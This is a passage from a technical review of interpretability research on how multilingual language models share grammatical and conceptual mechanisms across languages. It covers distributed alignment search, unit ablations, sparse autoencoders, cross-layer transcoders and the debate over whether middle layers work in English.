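Testing neurons one at a time can miss information that a model spreads across several of them. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a tiny network that takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer "true" only when both are 1. It has two hidden neurons:

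h₁ = 0.94 x₁ − 0.34 x₂

h₂ = 0.34 x₁ + 0.94 x₂

The network outputs "true" when h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. For the inputs (0, 1), h₁ is −0.34 and h₂ is 0.94, which add up to 0.60, so the output is "false". For (1, 1), they are 0.60 and 1.28, which add up to 1.88, so the output is "true".

The network keeps the first input separate, along a line tilted 20 degrees from the axis of h₁. Swapping the values along that line gives the right answer for every input. If h₁ itself stored the first input, copying h₁ from the (1, 1) run into the (0, 1) run would make the network behave as if both inputs were 1. But the sum is only 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the answer stays "false". A researcher who tried only this copy might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't keep the first input separate.

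In a language model, this swap is the update that Boguraev and colleagues used, which gives a vector b the value of its partner s along a direction a:

b′ = b + ((s − b)·a) a

For example, take b = (1, 2), s = (6, 2) and a = (0.6, 0.8). The difference s − b is (5, 0), and its component along a is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3. Adding 3a, or (1.8, 2.4), to b gives b′ = (2.8, 4.4), which matches s along a (both 5.2) and matches b at right angles to a (both 0.4).

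Distributed alignment search finds the direction a. It starts from a random direction, makes the swap on pairs of sentences, and adjusts the direction step by step to make the model more likely to give the partner sentence's answer. The model's weights stay fixed. Geiger and colleagues allow swaps along several directions at once, but one is enough for a two-way distinction such as singular and plural.

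*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) measures the effect of a swap with a log odds-ratio, which equals the change in the logit difference. If "is" has a logit 3 higher than "are" before the swap and 2 lower afterwards, the score is 5.

Arora and colleagues also found that the search is powerful enough to produce effects that have little to do with how the model normally works. Across 29 English tasks in Pythia-1b, its directions scored 10.74 on average, compared with 3.66 for directions taken from a linear classifier. But the search also did well when they replaced the right answers with arbitrary words, such as "dog" for "he" and "give" for "she". After they subtracted the scores on this meaningless task, the search scored lower than the classifier (3.34 against 4.24). It even found some effect in a model that had not yet learned anything.

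A strong effect in the language used to train a direction is weak evidence about the model. Transfer to another language is better evidence, because training on English, for example, rewards a direction only for changing English words.

### Three constructions in fifteen languages

Boguraev and colleagues applied this method in August 2026 to three constructions:

| Construction | First sentence | Second sentence | Languages |
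|---|---|---|---|
| Number agreement | "The man near the cabinet" → "is" | "The men near the cabinet" → "are" | 12 |
| Pronoun gender | "James lied because" → "he" | "Mary lied because" → "she" | 13 |
| Filler-gap question | "I know that she saw" → "the" | "I know what she saw" → full stop | 7 |

In the filler-gap sentences, "what" stands for the thing she saw, so the object's usual place after "saw" is empty. The model has to use "what" to predict that the sentence can end there. The pronoun sentences involve a strong expectation rather than a rule, since "James lied because she told him to" is also correct.

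The variety among the fifteen languages is limited, since all those in the number agreement and filler-gap tests are Indo-European. Chinese, Japanese and Korean appear only in the pronoun test, where a title or suffix helps show the person's gender, as in 何先生 (Mr He) and 袁夫人 (Mrs Yuan).

The four models were mGPT (1.3 billion parameters) and Tiny Aya (3.4 billion), both designed to be multilingual, and the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2. Accuracy was at least 90% in 115 of the 128 combinations of model, language and construction. Boguraev and colleagues trained a separate direction for every layer and for three positions in each sentence. They trained each direction for 100 steps of four pairs and tested it on 100 new pairs.

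Transfer between languages was well above both main controls (unrelated continuations and other constructions) in every model, for every construction and at every position. The swap consistently worked best at the word that differs between the two sentences in early layers, and at the words that follow it in later layers. This suggests that the model passes the information forward in much the same way in different languages.

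The control with unrelated continuations is easier to pass than the one Arora and colleagues used, because Boguraev and colleagues tested only directions trained on the real task and didn't train new ones on meaningless answers. Passing this easier control shows that a direction affects particular words, but not that the model relied on that direction before the search found it.

Boguraev and colleagues also tested transfer with other words, such as "has" and "have" instead of "is" and "are". For number agreement, transfer was again clearly above both controls. For filler-gap questions, it was mostly not significantly above the score for unrelated words. They attribute this to the small number of languages and to dividing the transfer scores by the within-language scores, which were very high. They couldn't test pronouns this way because few languages have a suitable alternative to "he" and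 "she". The evidence for a general mechanism, rather than one tied to a few words, is therefore strongest for number agreement.

### Grammatical distance, family and model size

Boguraev and colleagues measured grammatical differences between languages with lang2vec, a database that lists each language's properties, such as whether the object comes after the verb. The typological distance between two languages is one minus the cosine of the angle between their lists. With only four properties, for example, the distance between (1, 1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, 0, 1) would be 1 − 2/(√3 × √2), or about 0.18. The distance ranges from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with no property in common.

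They then fitted a regression for each construction and position, predicting the transfer score from this distance, the size of the model and the interaction of the two. Greater distance went with less transfer in every case:

| Construction | Effect of distance at the three positions |
|---|---|
| Number agreement | −0.58, −0.56, −0.43 |
| Pronoun gender | −0.46, −0.32, −0.50 |
| Filler-gap question | −0.54, −0.78, −1.04 |

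Each figure is the change in the score when the distance grows by one standard deviation. Because the score is a logarithm, a change of −0.32 reduces the odds ratio by about 27%, and a change of −1.04 reduces it by about 65%.

The filler-gap figures may be too large because the regression seems to include each direction's score in its own training language, where the distance is zero and the score is usually highest. These cases make up 7 of the 49 pairs of training and test languages for filler-gap questions but only 12 of 144 for number agreement, and their scores were also much higher for filler-gap questions. Leaving them out would show how much distance matters between different languages.

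Language family only partly predicts transfer between languages. For number agreement, transfer was significantly higher within a family than overall at the middle position ("near") in all four models, but only in some models at the other positions. Filler-gap questions showed no significant difference. When Boguraev and colleagues grouped languages by their patterns of transfer, the Romance, Germanic and Slavic languages tended to fall near their relatives, but the groups overlapped a good deal.

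Smaller models were expected to share more, because a model with fewer parameters has less room for separate mechanisms. Size had no significant effect at any position, and seven of the nine estimates suggested more transfer in larger models. A comparison of four models, with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters, could detect only a large effect, so this doesn't show that size is irrelevant. Distance between languages mattered slightly more in the larger models at three of the six agreement positions.

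### Hub languages

A language might also transfer well because the model saw a lot of it in training. Boguraev and colleagues tested this in mGPT, the only model they studied with public training data. They drew a link from one language to another whenever transfer in that direction exceeded a threshold, then counted each language's outgoing and incoming links over a range of thresholds.

They had expected common languages to be good sources of transfer and rare ones to be good recipients. Instead, the same languages tended to be good at both, with correlations between outgoing and incoming transfer of 0.70 for number agreement, 0.89 for pronoun gender and 0.44 for filler-gap questions. They call these languages hubs. Hubs tended to be languages whose grammar is close to that of the others in the sample:

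| Correlation of a language's hub score with | Number agreement | Pronoun gender | Filler-gap question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical closeness to the other languages | 0.59 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| Amount of training text | 0.23 | 0.72 | 0.20 |

These correlations are based on only 7 to 13 languages, so Boguraev and colleagues call the results suggestive. With seven languages, a correlation of 0.75 has a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.96. For pronoun gender, the amount of training text predicts sharing nearly as well as grammatical similarity does, so the data don't rule out training text as the explanation.

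The hubs also largely result from the effect of grammatical distance. If transfer falls as grammars diverge, a language close to most of the others will have high average transfer in both directions. Half of the twelve languages in the number agreement test are Romance, so a Romance language has a good chance of being a hub. A sample with more Turkic or Bantu languages might have different hubs.

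### Units that separate correct from incorrect sentences

Kryvosheieva and colleagues, in a study from July 2026, returned to single entries of the residual stream, which they call units, and covered many more languages. They worked with pairs of sentences in which one is correct and the other contains a grammatical mistake. For each unit, they recorded the size of its activation at the last token, ignoring the sign, and calculated a t-statistic:

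t = (mean for correct sentences − mean for incorrect ones) / standard error of the difference

They kept the 1% of units with the highest values. In Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers and 2,560 units per layer, this is 870 of 87,040 units. Two random sets of this size would share about 1% of their members.

They first tested whether these units affect the models' behaviour, using 67 English phenomena and seven models of 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. They selected the units using half of the sentences, set them to zero, and used the other half to test whether each model still gave the correct sentence a higher probability than the incorrect one. Accuracy fell by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 when they set random units to zero.

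The average hides large differences between models. Gemma 3 lost 20.91 points and Mistral 12.72, while four others lost between 3.9 and 5.5. DeepSeek lost only 0.76, so there is little evidence that the selected units matter there at all. The advantage over random units also depends on how the ablation works:

| Ablation | Loss from selected units | Loss from random units |
|---|---|---|
| Top 0.5%, set to zero | 5.34 | 0.97 |
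| Top 1%, set to zero | 7.61 | 1.68 |
| Top 1%, set to an average | 7.88 | 5.82 |
| Top 5%, set to zero | 15.17 | 12.72 |

Removing 5% of the units does so much general damage that the choice of units hardly matters. The mean-ablation result is harder to interpret because Kryvosheieva and colleagues set every selected unit to the same value, the mean over all units in all layers, instead of its own mean. In most of the models this value is close to zero, so mean ablation is nearly the same as zero ablation. In GPT-2 XL it is often far from zero, which may explain much of the extra damage from ablating random units. The clearest causal evidence therefore comes from Mistral and Gemma 3, the model used in all the comparisons between languages.

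### Russian, Chinese and 57 languages

Within English, different kinds of agreement shared more units with one another than with other grammatical phenomena. Subject–verb agreement, agreement between a noun and its determiner ("this book", "these books") and agreement between a reflexive pronoun and its antecedent overlapped with one another by 15% to 23% on average, and with other phenomena by 6% to 8%.

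The units for agreement in Russian overlapped with those for agreement in English by 9.99% on average, ten times the chance level. Their overlap with units for other English phenomena was about half as large. But two kinds of agreement within Russian shared more than 20% of their units, so much of what the model uses for Russian agreement is specific to Russian.

The average overlap between Chinese and English was only 2.22%, and most of it came from Chinese classifiers. These words link a number to a noun and have to suit the noun, somewhat like "sheets" in "two sheets of paper". The units for classifiers overlapped 3.97% with English agreement units and 2.32% with other English units. The units for the number and gender of Chinese pronouns overlapped about 1% with English agreement units, the level expected by chance.

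Chinese grammar differs from English more than Russian grammar does, which could explain the lower figure. But the tests also differ, because Russian has subject–verb agreement and Chinese doesn't. The Chinese comparison therefore partly matches one kind of agreement against another. Kinds of agreement don't group together within Chinese either, since the classifier units overlapped less with the pronoun units (0.54%) than with units for phenomena unrelated to agreement (2.13%).

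The larger comparison avoids this problem by using only subject–verb agreement in number. Kryvosheieva and colleagues calculated the overlap for every pair among 90 languages. It ranged from zero, for instance between Tamil and Breton, to 71.84% between Serbo-Croatian and Czech. For 57 of the languages, lang2vec has a complete list of grammatical properties. Across 1,586 pairs of these languages, the rank correlation between grammatical similarity and overlap was 0.46.

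This relationship is moderate, with similarity accounting for about a fifth of the variation in the ranking of the pairs. The published p-value, about 8 × 10⁻⁸⁴, greatly overstates the certainty because each language appears in dozens of pairs, so the pairs are not independent. A fairer test would randomly reassign the lists of properties to languages many times and recalculate the correlation each time.

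Part of the pattern could also come from how the units were measured. Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared the units found with two halves of the sentences in English, Russian and Chinese, but not in the 57 languages, so some low overlaps may reflect unreliable sets of units. The method also records activations at the end of the sentence, which is often the verb in languages that put the verb last, whereas in English other words may follow the verb. Word order is one of the properties in lang2vec, so two languages with different word orders could share fewer units partly because the method records the model's activations at a different stage.

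### Detecting a mistake and computing agreement

A unit reaches the top 1% by responding differently to correct and incorrect sentences, which isn't the same as computing agreement. A unit that records that the subject is plural would help the model predict "are" over "is", but the method would miss the unit if its value were the same after "the men are" as after "the men is". A unit that responds to any unexpected word would be selected, although it plays no part in predicting the verb.

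Kryvosheieva and colleagues tested this partly by replacing a noun or verb in correct sentences with another of similar length and frequency. The new sentences were still grammatical but had a different and often odd meaning. The units that distinguished the original sentences from the new ones overlapped with the agreement units by 13.33% on average. This is slightly less than the overlap between different kinds of agreement, but about twice the overlap between agreement and other grammatical phenomena. Some of the agreement units therefore seem to respond to improbable words in general, and such units could easily be shared by many languages.

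The ablation results suggest that the units do more than react to a finished sentence. By the last token, the model has already assigned a probability to every word in the sentence, so a unit active only at that point couldn't affect accuracy. In Gemma 3 and Mistral, at least, the selected units must also act earlier, perhaps by computing agreement or by lowering the probability of the words that come after a mistake.

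Kryvosheieva and colleagues ran these ablations only in English. Removing the units that English agreement shares with Russian and then testing both languages would show whether those units matter in both. The directions that Boguraev and colleagues found don't have this weakness, because both sentences in each pair are correct and the test is whether the model changes its next word.

### Shared grammar or shared words

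The two studies have different weaknesses, so their agreement makes it more likely that similar languages share more. But both measure similarity with lang2vec, and a correlation with grammatical distance doesn't show that grammar causes the sharing.

Boguraev and colleagues compared the distance with four other measures. Two measure how similar the languages' tokens are, one in the paper's test sentences and the other in a large set of translated texts. The third counts matching properties in Grambank, a separate database of grammar. The fourth is the proportion of cognates, words with a common ancestor, such as English "night" and German "Nacht". Languages that were close on one measure tended to be close on all the others, and there were too few languages to separate the measures' effects. Kryvosheieva and colleagues don't adjust for vocabulary, and their most similar pair, Serbo-Croatian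 and Czech, has many cognates.

Shared tokens can't be the whole explanation, because Boguraev and colleagues also found transfer above the controls between languages with different scripts. But Russian, Bulgarian and Farsi are related to English and share cognates with it, despite their different scripts. Only the pronoun test includes languages from other families, and there a direction that represents "this person is female" could transfer because of its meaning, without any shared grammar. Gidi and colleagues provide some evidence from outside the Indo-European family, since the similarity they found among conjugating languages wasn't confined to close relatives.

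Boguraev and colleagues also argue that a simple dictionary-like link between "is" and its translations should work equally well for every language, so the effect of distance counts against it. This argument is weaker than their test with new verbs, because a model may learn more accurate translations between languages with similar words and word order. A dictionary-like link would then also work better for closer languages.

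When a model learns each language may matter too. Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models*, trained small models, each on English and one other language. They found that the English grammar neurons of two models overlapped more when their other languages were grammatically similar, but only if English came later in training.

Some comparisons could separate the effect of grammar from that of vocabulary. Serbian is written in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, so switching alphabets would change the tokens but keep the grammar and words the same. Japanese shares many characters and words with Chinese, but its grammar is very different from that of Chinese and much closer to that of Korean, which uses another script. All three languages are in the pronoun test. If a direction trained on Japanese transferred better to Korean than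 to Chinese, grammar would be the more likely explanation, while the opposite result would point to vocabulary.

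## Shared and language-specific features inside circuits

Kryvosheieva and colleagues counted single entries of the residual stream, which are awkward units for comparing languages because one entry often takes part in several unrelated computations. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (Brinkmann, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) mentions a neuron in a small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Trained directions avoid this problem, but the researcher has to decide in advance which distinction to look for. Several groups have instead broken models' activations down into features, which are directions that each represent one recognisable property, using methods that don't require the researcher to specify those properties beforehand.

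### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary of features from a model's activations. It rewrites each activation vector x as a sum:

x = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + error

The vectors v₁, v₂, … are the features, b is a constant vector, and each f measures how strongly its feature is active. Training penalises both error and active features, so only a few out of tens of thousands are active on any one token. On the French word "chats" (cats), for example, a "plural noun" feature and an "animal" feature might be active while nearly all the others are zero.

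The method misses anything in the error term, and it captures poorly any properties that the model doesn't store linearly. The dictionary also depends on the text used to train it. Because the method describes the model's state at one point, it doesn't show how the model reached that state.

### Grammatical features in 23 languages

Brinkmann and colleagues trained autoencoders on the middle layer of two models from 2024. Llama-3-8B was trained mostly on English text, while Aya-23-8B was built for 23 languages. For each language and grammatical concept, such as plural number or past tense, the researchers trained a classifier to detect the concept from the model's activations. They then estimated how much each autoencoder feature contributed to the classifier's decision and kept the 32 that contributed most.

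Up to 50% of these features were shared across languages for the same concept, measured as a Jaccard score. For two languages, a score of 50% means that about 21 of the 32 features on each list are shared. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender. The overlap was about as high in Llama as in Aya, so sharing doesn't seem to require a balanced mix of languages in training.

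Some of the features shared across languages serve more than one concept. The shared features for two different concepts overlapped by 13.9% on average, and those for "singular" and "masculine" by 40.6%. Brinkmann and colleagues point out that some overlap is expected because many languages express number and gender in a single ending or pronoun.

When they then removed every feature that ranked in the top 32 for at least two languages, the classifiers' accuracy in Llama fell to 61% on average, which they describe as near chance. Removing only the most widely shared quarter of those features cut it to 64%. The classifiers therefore depend mainly on a small set of features common to many languages. This doesn't show that Llama itself depends on them when it writes, and Brinkmann and colleagues noticed that some features with a large effect on a classifier had little effect on the model's output.

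To test the effect on output directly, the researchers changed a single shared feature while Llama translated between English, French, German and Turkish. They set the feature to an artificially high or low value to change the translation's tense, gender or number. This often worked and rarely affected the other two properties, but for some concepts it often failed. The researchers chose each feature by hand and had to tune its strength for each concept and language, and extreme values sometimes made the model produce nonsense.

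The autoencoders may make languages appear to share more features than they do, because Brinkmann and colleagues trained them on mostly English text. They checked the Llama autoencoder by replacing the model's activations with the reconstruction (the sum without the error term) and measuring how well Llama still predicted text. A score of 1 means Llama predicted text as well as before, and 0 means it did no better than with the activations set to zero. The autoencoder scored 0.93 in English and French, 0.85 in Turkish and 0.81 in Chinese. Features that Llama uses only in Chinese are more likely to be missing from the dictionary, in which case the comparison would not count them.

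### Transcoders and attribution graphs

To trace a circuit, researchers also need to know how one feature produces another. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explain in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* that feed-forward layers make this difficult because a typical feature combines a very large number of neurons, each with its own non-linear response. They used a transcoder, a wider network with only a few features active at a time. Unlike an autoencoder, which reconstructs its input, a transcoder predicts the feed-forward layer's output from the layer's input.

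In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that reads from one layer can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones:

feature strengths at layer k = ReLU(E × input to layer k + constant)

output of layer m ≈ sum over layers k up to m of D(k, m) × feature strengths at layer k + constant

ReLU sets negative values to zero, and E and the D matrices are learned. If the model carries the same feature through ten layers, the cross-layer transcoder can represent it once instead of ten times.

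*Circuit Tracing*, a 2025 methods paper from Anthropic, describes how to replace a model's feed-forward layers with a cross-layer transcoder and trace the transcoder's features on one prompt. This produces an attribution graph, in which the nodes are the active features and the links show how strongly each feature drives another or the final answer. Researchers delete the weak nodes and links, then manually group features with similar meanings.

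The graph takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it doesn't show why a head attends where it does. It also includes uninterpretable error nodes for the part of the computation that the transcoder fails to reproduce. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried.

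A graph can also be wrong about the steps it does show. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) tested a cross-layer transcoder on a toy logic network with a known circuit. The transcoder sometimes replaced a chain of steps with a sum of one-step links that gave the same answer, and the usual penalty on active features encouraged this. In a multilingual model, a graph could in principle link a French input directly to a shared concept and leave out an intermediate English step.

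### "The opposite of small" in three languages

Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024, using a transcoder with 30 million features. They asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The prompts share no words, and each ends with an opening quotation mark, so the next token has to be the answer.

The three graphs have much the same structure. Early features at the word "small", "petit" or "小" represent small size. At the end of the prompt, other features represent the request for an antonym. Together, the two groups activate features that promote words for "large". Separately, language-specific features respond to cues such as a quotation mark in a French context. They activate output features for the corresponding language, which turn "large" into "grand" in French or "大" in Chinese.

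Lindsey and colleagues labelled 27 features as belonging to the multilingual part of the circuit, and 20 of them were active on all three prompts. Only 10 appeared in all three graphs after weak nodes were removed. Most of the shared features are therefore present in all three languages, but which ones strongly influence the answer varies considerably. Franco and colleagues found something similar for indirect objects, where the same heads were active in several languages but responded to partly different signals.

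To test the graphs, the researchers changed one part of the computation at a time in Haiku itself:

| Part changed | Features removed | Features added | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | antonym | synonym, from an English prompt | a synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Operand | small size | heat, from an English prompt | the opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| Output language | cues for the original language | cues for another language | the opposite of "small" in the new language |

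The first two swaps show cross-lingual transfer because features taken from English prompts also worked in French and Chinese. The third swap shows that the model keeps the output language largely separate from the question. Earlier patching experiments couldn't show this because both prompts in each pair were in the same language.

The synonym features had to be set to about six times their normal strength, so the test put Haiku in a state it would be unlikely to reach on its own. However, the answer changed at about four times normal strength in all three languages. If the circuit worked best in English and only approximately in French and Chinese, one might expect the English features to change the answer at a lower strength in English.

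The graphs also leave out one of the most important links, the one from the antonym features to the "large" features. The antonym features seem to affect the "large" features by changing where attention heads attend, which the method can't trace. Lindsey and colleagues can therefore show that the antonym features matter in each language, but not that the same heads connect them to "large".

### More sharing in a larger model

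One prompt in three languages could be a special case, so Lindsey and colleagues also compared ordinary paragraphs on many topics with their translations. For each pair of languages and each layer, they calculated the Jaccard score between the sets of features active in the two versions. They used unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages as a baseline. Translations shared the most features in the middle layers, while the first and last layers were highly language-specific.

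Haiku shared a larger proportion of its features across languages than a smaller model did, especially between Chinese and the two languages written in the Latin alphabet. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Haiku's proportion was more than twice the smaller model's. The comparison covers only two models, each with its own transcoder, and the overlap could change if a transcoder's dictionary divided concepts more finely or more coarsely. The verb conjugation study, which compared attention heads in open models, found no consistent increase in sharing with model size.

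The measure also counts a feature as shared if it is active anywhere in both paragraphs, whatever it does there. As the antonym prompts show, a feature can be active in three languages but have a strong influence in only one or two.

### Models trained on different mixtures of languages

Haiku's training data isn't public, so nobody outside Anthropic can say how its mix of languages affected the circuit. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained their own models to study the effect of the language mix. They used English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese. English made up 20%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the data, and the other four languages split the rest equally. For each mixture, they trained a 12-layer model with about 178 million parameters on web text and a 4-layer model with about 69 million on simple stories.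 They also trained transcoders on equal amounts of each language, which avoids the English bias in Brinkmann and colleagues' dictionary.

They scored each feature by how evenly it responds to the five languages. If p is the proportion of a feature's active text samples that come from a given language, then:

multilingual score = −(sum of p × log p over the five languages) / log 5

A feature that responds to only one language scores 0, and one that responds equally to all five scores 1. A feature that responds equally to French and German, and to no other language, scores log 2 / log 5, or about 0.43.

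In all the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the end. Llama-3.2-1B showed broadly the same pattern. This supports a picture of multilingual processing in three stages:

1. Early layers deal with the words and spelling of the input language.
2. Middle layers work with features that many languages share.
3. Late layers turn the result into words of the output language.

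The stages overlap, and some circuits don't follow them. In the 4-layer models, the score was similar in every layer, so the stages may separate only in deeper models. When the next word was a preposition or an article, most of the circuit was specific to one language throughout. In a few cases, the first layer already linked words with the same meaning in different languages.

#### Late features that select the language

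In the late layers, Harrasse and colleagues found a few features that are active on 50% to 100% of the tokens in one language. These features get language information from early features and from the tokens. That fits the Haiku experiment, where replacing early language cues changed the language of the answer.

The researchers switched off the late features for one language and added those for another, with strengths taken from a translated prompt. The right word in the new language rose considerably in the model's ranking, but to make it the top prediction, they usually had to change other features too or try a range of strengths. The late features therefore strongly influence the choice of language but don't determine it alone.

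Dominant languages had fewer of these features. Harrasse and colleagues suggest that the model produces English by default, unless other features push it towards another language.

They also report that when English made up 20% of the training text, about 77% of the language-specific features for the other four languages were also English features. At 90% English, the share was 84%. They take this as a sign that the other languages converge on English. But these figures don't fit the paper's definition, which assigns a feature to a language if at least half of the text samples that activate it are in that language. Each sample is in one language, so a feature could belong to two languages only if its samples were split evenly between them. Unless the researchers calculated the overlap in some other way, it should be close to zero.

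#### A shared feature that stays inactive

Shared features don't guarantee equal performance across languages. When Harrasse and colleagues asked their models for the opposite of "men", the model trained on 90% English failed in Arabic and tended to repeat the word. Its Arabic graph lacked a group of features for men and women that appeared in the English one. When the researchers added these features and weakened the ones that copy the word, the model gave the right answer. The later stages of the circuit could therefore use the shared features in Arabic, but the prompt hadn't activated them strongly enough.

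Tokenization may be part of the reason. Arabic words split into 1.97 tokens on average, versus 1.53 for English, and the splits rarely matched meaningful parts of the word. The early layers then had to reassemble words before they could activate shared features. This intervention also needed tuning, with strengths of up to 30 in either direction, so it shows that the route can work in Arabic but not how close the model was to using it.

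#### The model trained without English

Harrasse and colleagues trained another 12-layer model on equal amounts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese. Its multilingual score rose and fell in the same way, peaking in layers 5 and 6. A shared middle stage therefore doesn't require English or any other dominant language.

The paper calls the shared stage "a fundamental architectural property", which goes further than the evidence. All its web-text models have the same design and size, and the shallower models didn't show the pattern. The score also measures only how many languages activate a feature. In a model trained on 90% English, a feature could respond equally to all five languages and still resemble English more than the others.

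### Whether the shared stage is English

The main dispute about the middle layers is whether the model works in English there. One view is that a model trained mostly on English translates other languages into English, works out the answer and translates it back. Another is that it works with concepts that belong to no particular language. An intermediate position is that all languages share the same concepts, but these lie closer to English than to other languages.

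#### English words in the middle layers

*Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) started much of this debate. It used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream after a middle layer into token scores as if that layer were the last. The model tested was Llama-2, whose training text was about 90% English. In one task, the prompt contained four French words with their Chinese translations, and the model had to translate "fleur" (flower) into Chinese.

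In the largest version, which has 80 layers, the logit lens showed no clear prediction in the first 40. From about layer 41 to layer 70, the English word was more likely than the Chinese one, although the prompt contained no English. The Chinese word became more likely only in the last ten layers.

It is tempting to conclude that Llama-2 translates through English, but Wendler and colleagues don't. They argue that the middle layers hold concepts and that English words happen to lie closest to them. A small invented example shows how this could work. Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, one for the concept of a flower and one for language, with positive values for Chinese. The output vectors are (1, −0.5) for "flower" and (0.7, 0.7) for 花:

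| Residual stream | Score of "flower" | Score of 花 |
|---|---|---|
| Middle layer: (10, 0) | 10 | 7 |
| Late layer: (10, 5) | 7.5 | 10.5 |

In the middle layer, the language coordinate is zero, so the state contains nothing specific to English. The logit lens still gives "flower" about twenty times the probability of 花, because the English output vector has a larger concept component.

Wendler and colleagues also found that most of the middle-layer state points in directions that hardly affect the token scores. The logit lens can't show what the model stores there, which could include the target language and the rest of the context.

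Tokenization affects the result too. When the task was to repeat a Chinese word, the Chinese and English probabilities rose together. For the other languages, the English probability rose first. All the Chinese test words were single tokens, compared with 55% of the French ones, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian. English may therefore appear early partly because it has a convenient token for the concept.

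#### The case for English

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* that models make their main choices in English. They had four models write sentences in Dutch, French, German and Mandarin, and used the logit lens to check whether the English equivalent of each word appeared in an earlier layer. It did for 71% of the Mandarin words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first, but in Llama and Aya, articles, prepositions and conjunctions seldom did.

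These percentages have the same weakness as Wendler and colleagues' results, since a neutral concept could also look English through the logit lens. The steering experiment is stronger evidence. Schut and colleagues calculated directions for topics such as animals from sentences in each language, then added them while the model wrote in one of the languages. Directions from English sentences generally worked better than those from any other language, including the one the model was writing in. They reason that in a neutral space, directions from every language should have worked about equally well.

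A direction calculated from English sentences could be the best estimate of a topic even if the concept itself were neutral between languages. A direction calculated from a few sentences is only an estimate, and a model that handles English better may represent the topic more clearly in English sentences. Averaging over many more sentences in each language would help to test this, because random errors would shrink while a real bias toward English would remain.

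#### The case for shared concepts

*What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* (2025) cites results for two models with a strong Japanese component, LLM-jp and Swallow, a version of Llama-2 adapted to Japanese. In the middle stage, both default to their dominant training language rather than English. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) also notes that the pattern changes with the training mix, and that interventions can partly separate a concept from the language of the output. Together with the results from the model trained without English, this evidence suggests that the English bias comes from the training data and that the middle stage doesn't require English.

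Brinkmann and colleagues also favour the view that models share concepts across languages, though they expect those concepts to be biased towards the way English handles them. Their autoencoder couldn't detect such a bias, and training it mostly on English text may have introduced one.

Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the middle layers of Claude 3.5 Haiku use genuinely multilingual features, but that English is the default output. The features for "large" often have stronger direct links to the English words than to the French or Chinese ones, which depend more on additional language-specific features. This would also explain why the logit lens so often produces English words, since a multilingual feature with strong direct links to English would decode to English words before the late layers act.

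The evidence fits this intermediate position better than translation into English and back. But Lindsey and colleagues took the replacement synonym and heat features only from English prompts, which is a serious gap. If the concepts are language-neutral, features taken from Chinese prompts should work about as well in English as those from English prompts do in Chinese. If they worked much less well, that would support Schut and colleagues' view.

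#### Grammar and function words

Most of the evidence for English concerns nouns and verbs, so it may have little bearing on the grammatical circuits in earlier experiments. The information that a subject is plural isn't an English word, and the logit lens can't easily show what language it is in.

Findings differ even for function words such as "the" and "of". *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) studied a model producing Norwegian Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, from English prompts. The total probability of English function words rose from about 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% by layer 33. This total covers all English function words, whereas Schut and colleagues looked for the English equivalent of each particular function word. The rise could therefore reflect a general tendency to write English, which the English prompts may have strengthened.

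*Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) suggests that layer 14 of Llama 3 carries French word order separately from French words. While the model was translating from English into German, which puts adjectives before nouns, the researchers replaced its layer 14 activations with those from a translation into French, where the adjective usually comes second. The German noun then began to compete with the adjective for first place. The English noun also became more prominent in the middle layers, but because the source text was English, this doesn't show that Llama 3 would use English as an intermediate step when translating from French to German.

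## How sharing develops during training

A model that uses one mechanism for two languages could have learned a separate mechanism for each and merged them later, or it could have used one mechanism for both almost from the start. Researchers can tell these histories apart with checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Few developers of multilingual models publish checkpoints, and much of the evidence comes from BLOOM, which has between four and eight public checkpoints for each model size.

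### Agreement heads in BLOOM

Gidi and colleagues mapped the attention heads for verb conjugation at eight checkpoints of BLOOM-1b7, from step 1,000 to step 300,000. With every recovery measure the researchers used, the maps for different languages tended to become more alike during training, though less steadily for minimal-pair recovery, which isolates the choice between verb forms. Some language pairs converged quickly and then levelled off, while others converged more gradually.

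Part of this rise may come from noise, as in the 29-language comparison, because the maps are less reliable when the model has barely learned to conjugate. For example, sharing might stay constant, with a true correlation of 0.7 between two languages. If two maps of the same language correlate at 0.3 early in training and at 0.8 later, the measured similarity between the languages will still rise from 0.21 to 0.56.

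### Neurons for the same concept

In *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression*, Riemenschneider and Frank (2025) studied neurons that respond to particular concepts, such as "earthquake" or "joy". For each of 200 concepts, they collected English sentences that contain it and 1,000 that don't, and machine-translated them. They scored every feed-forward neuron in BLOOM-560M, separately in each language, by how well its activation distinguished the two groups of sentences.

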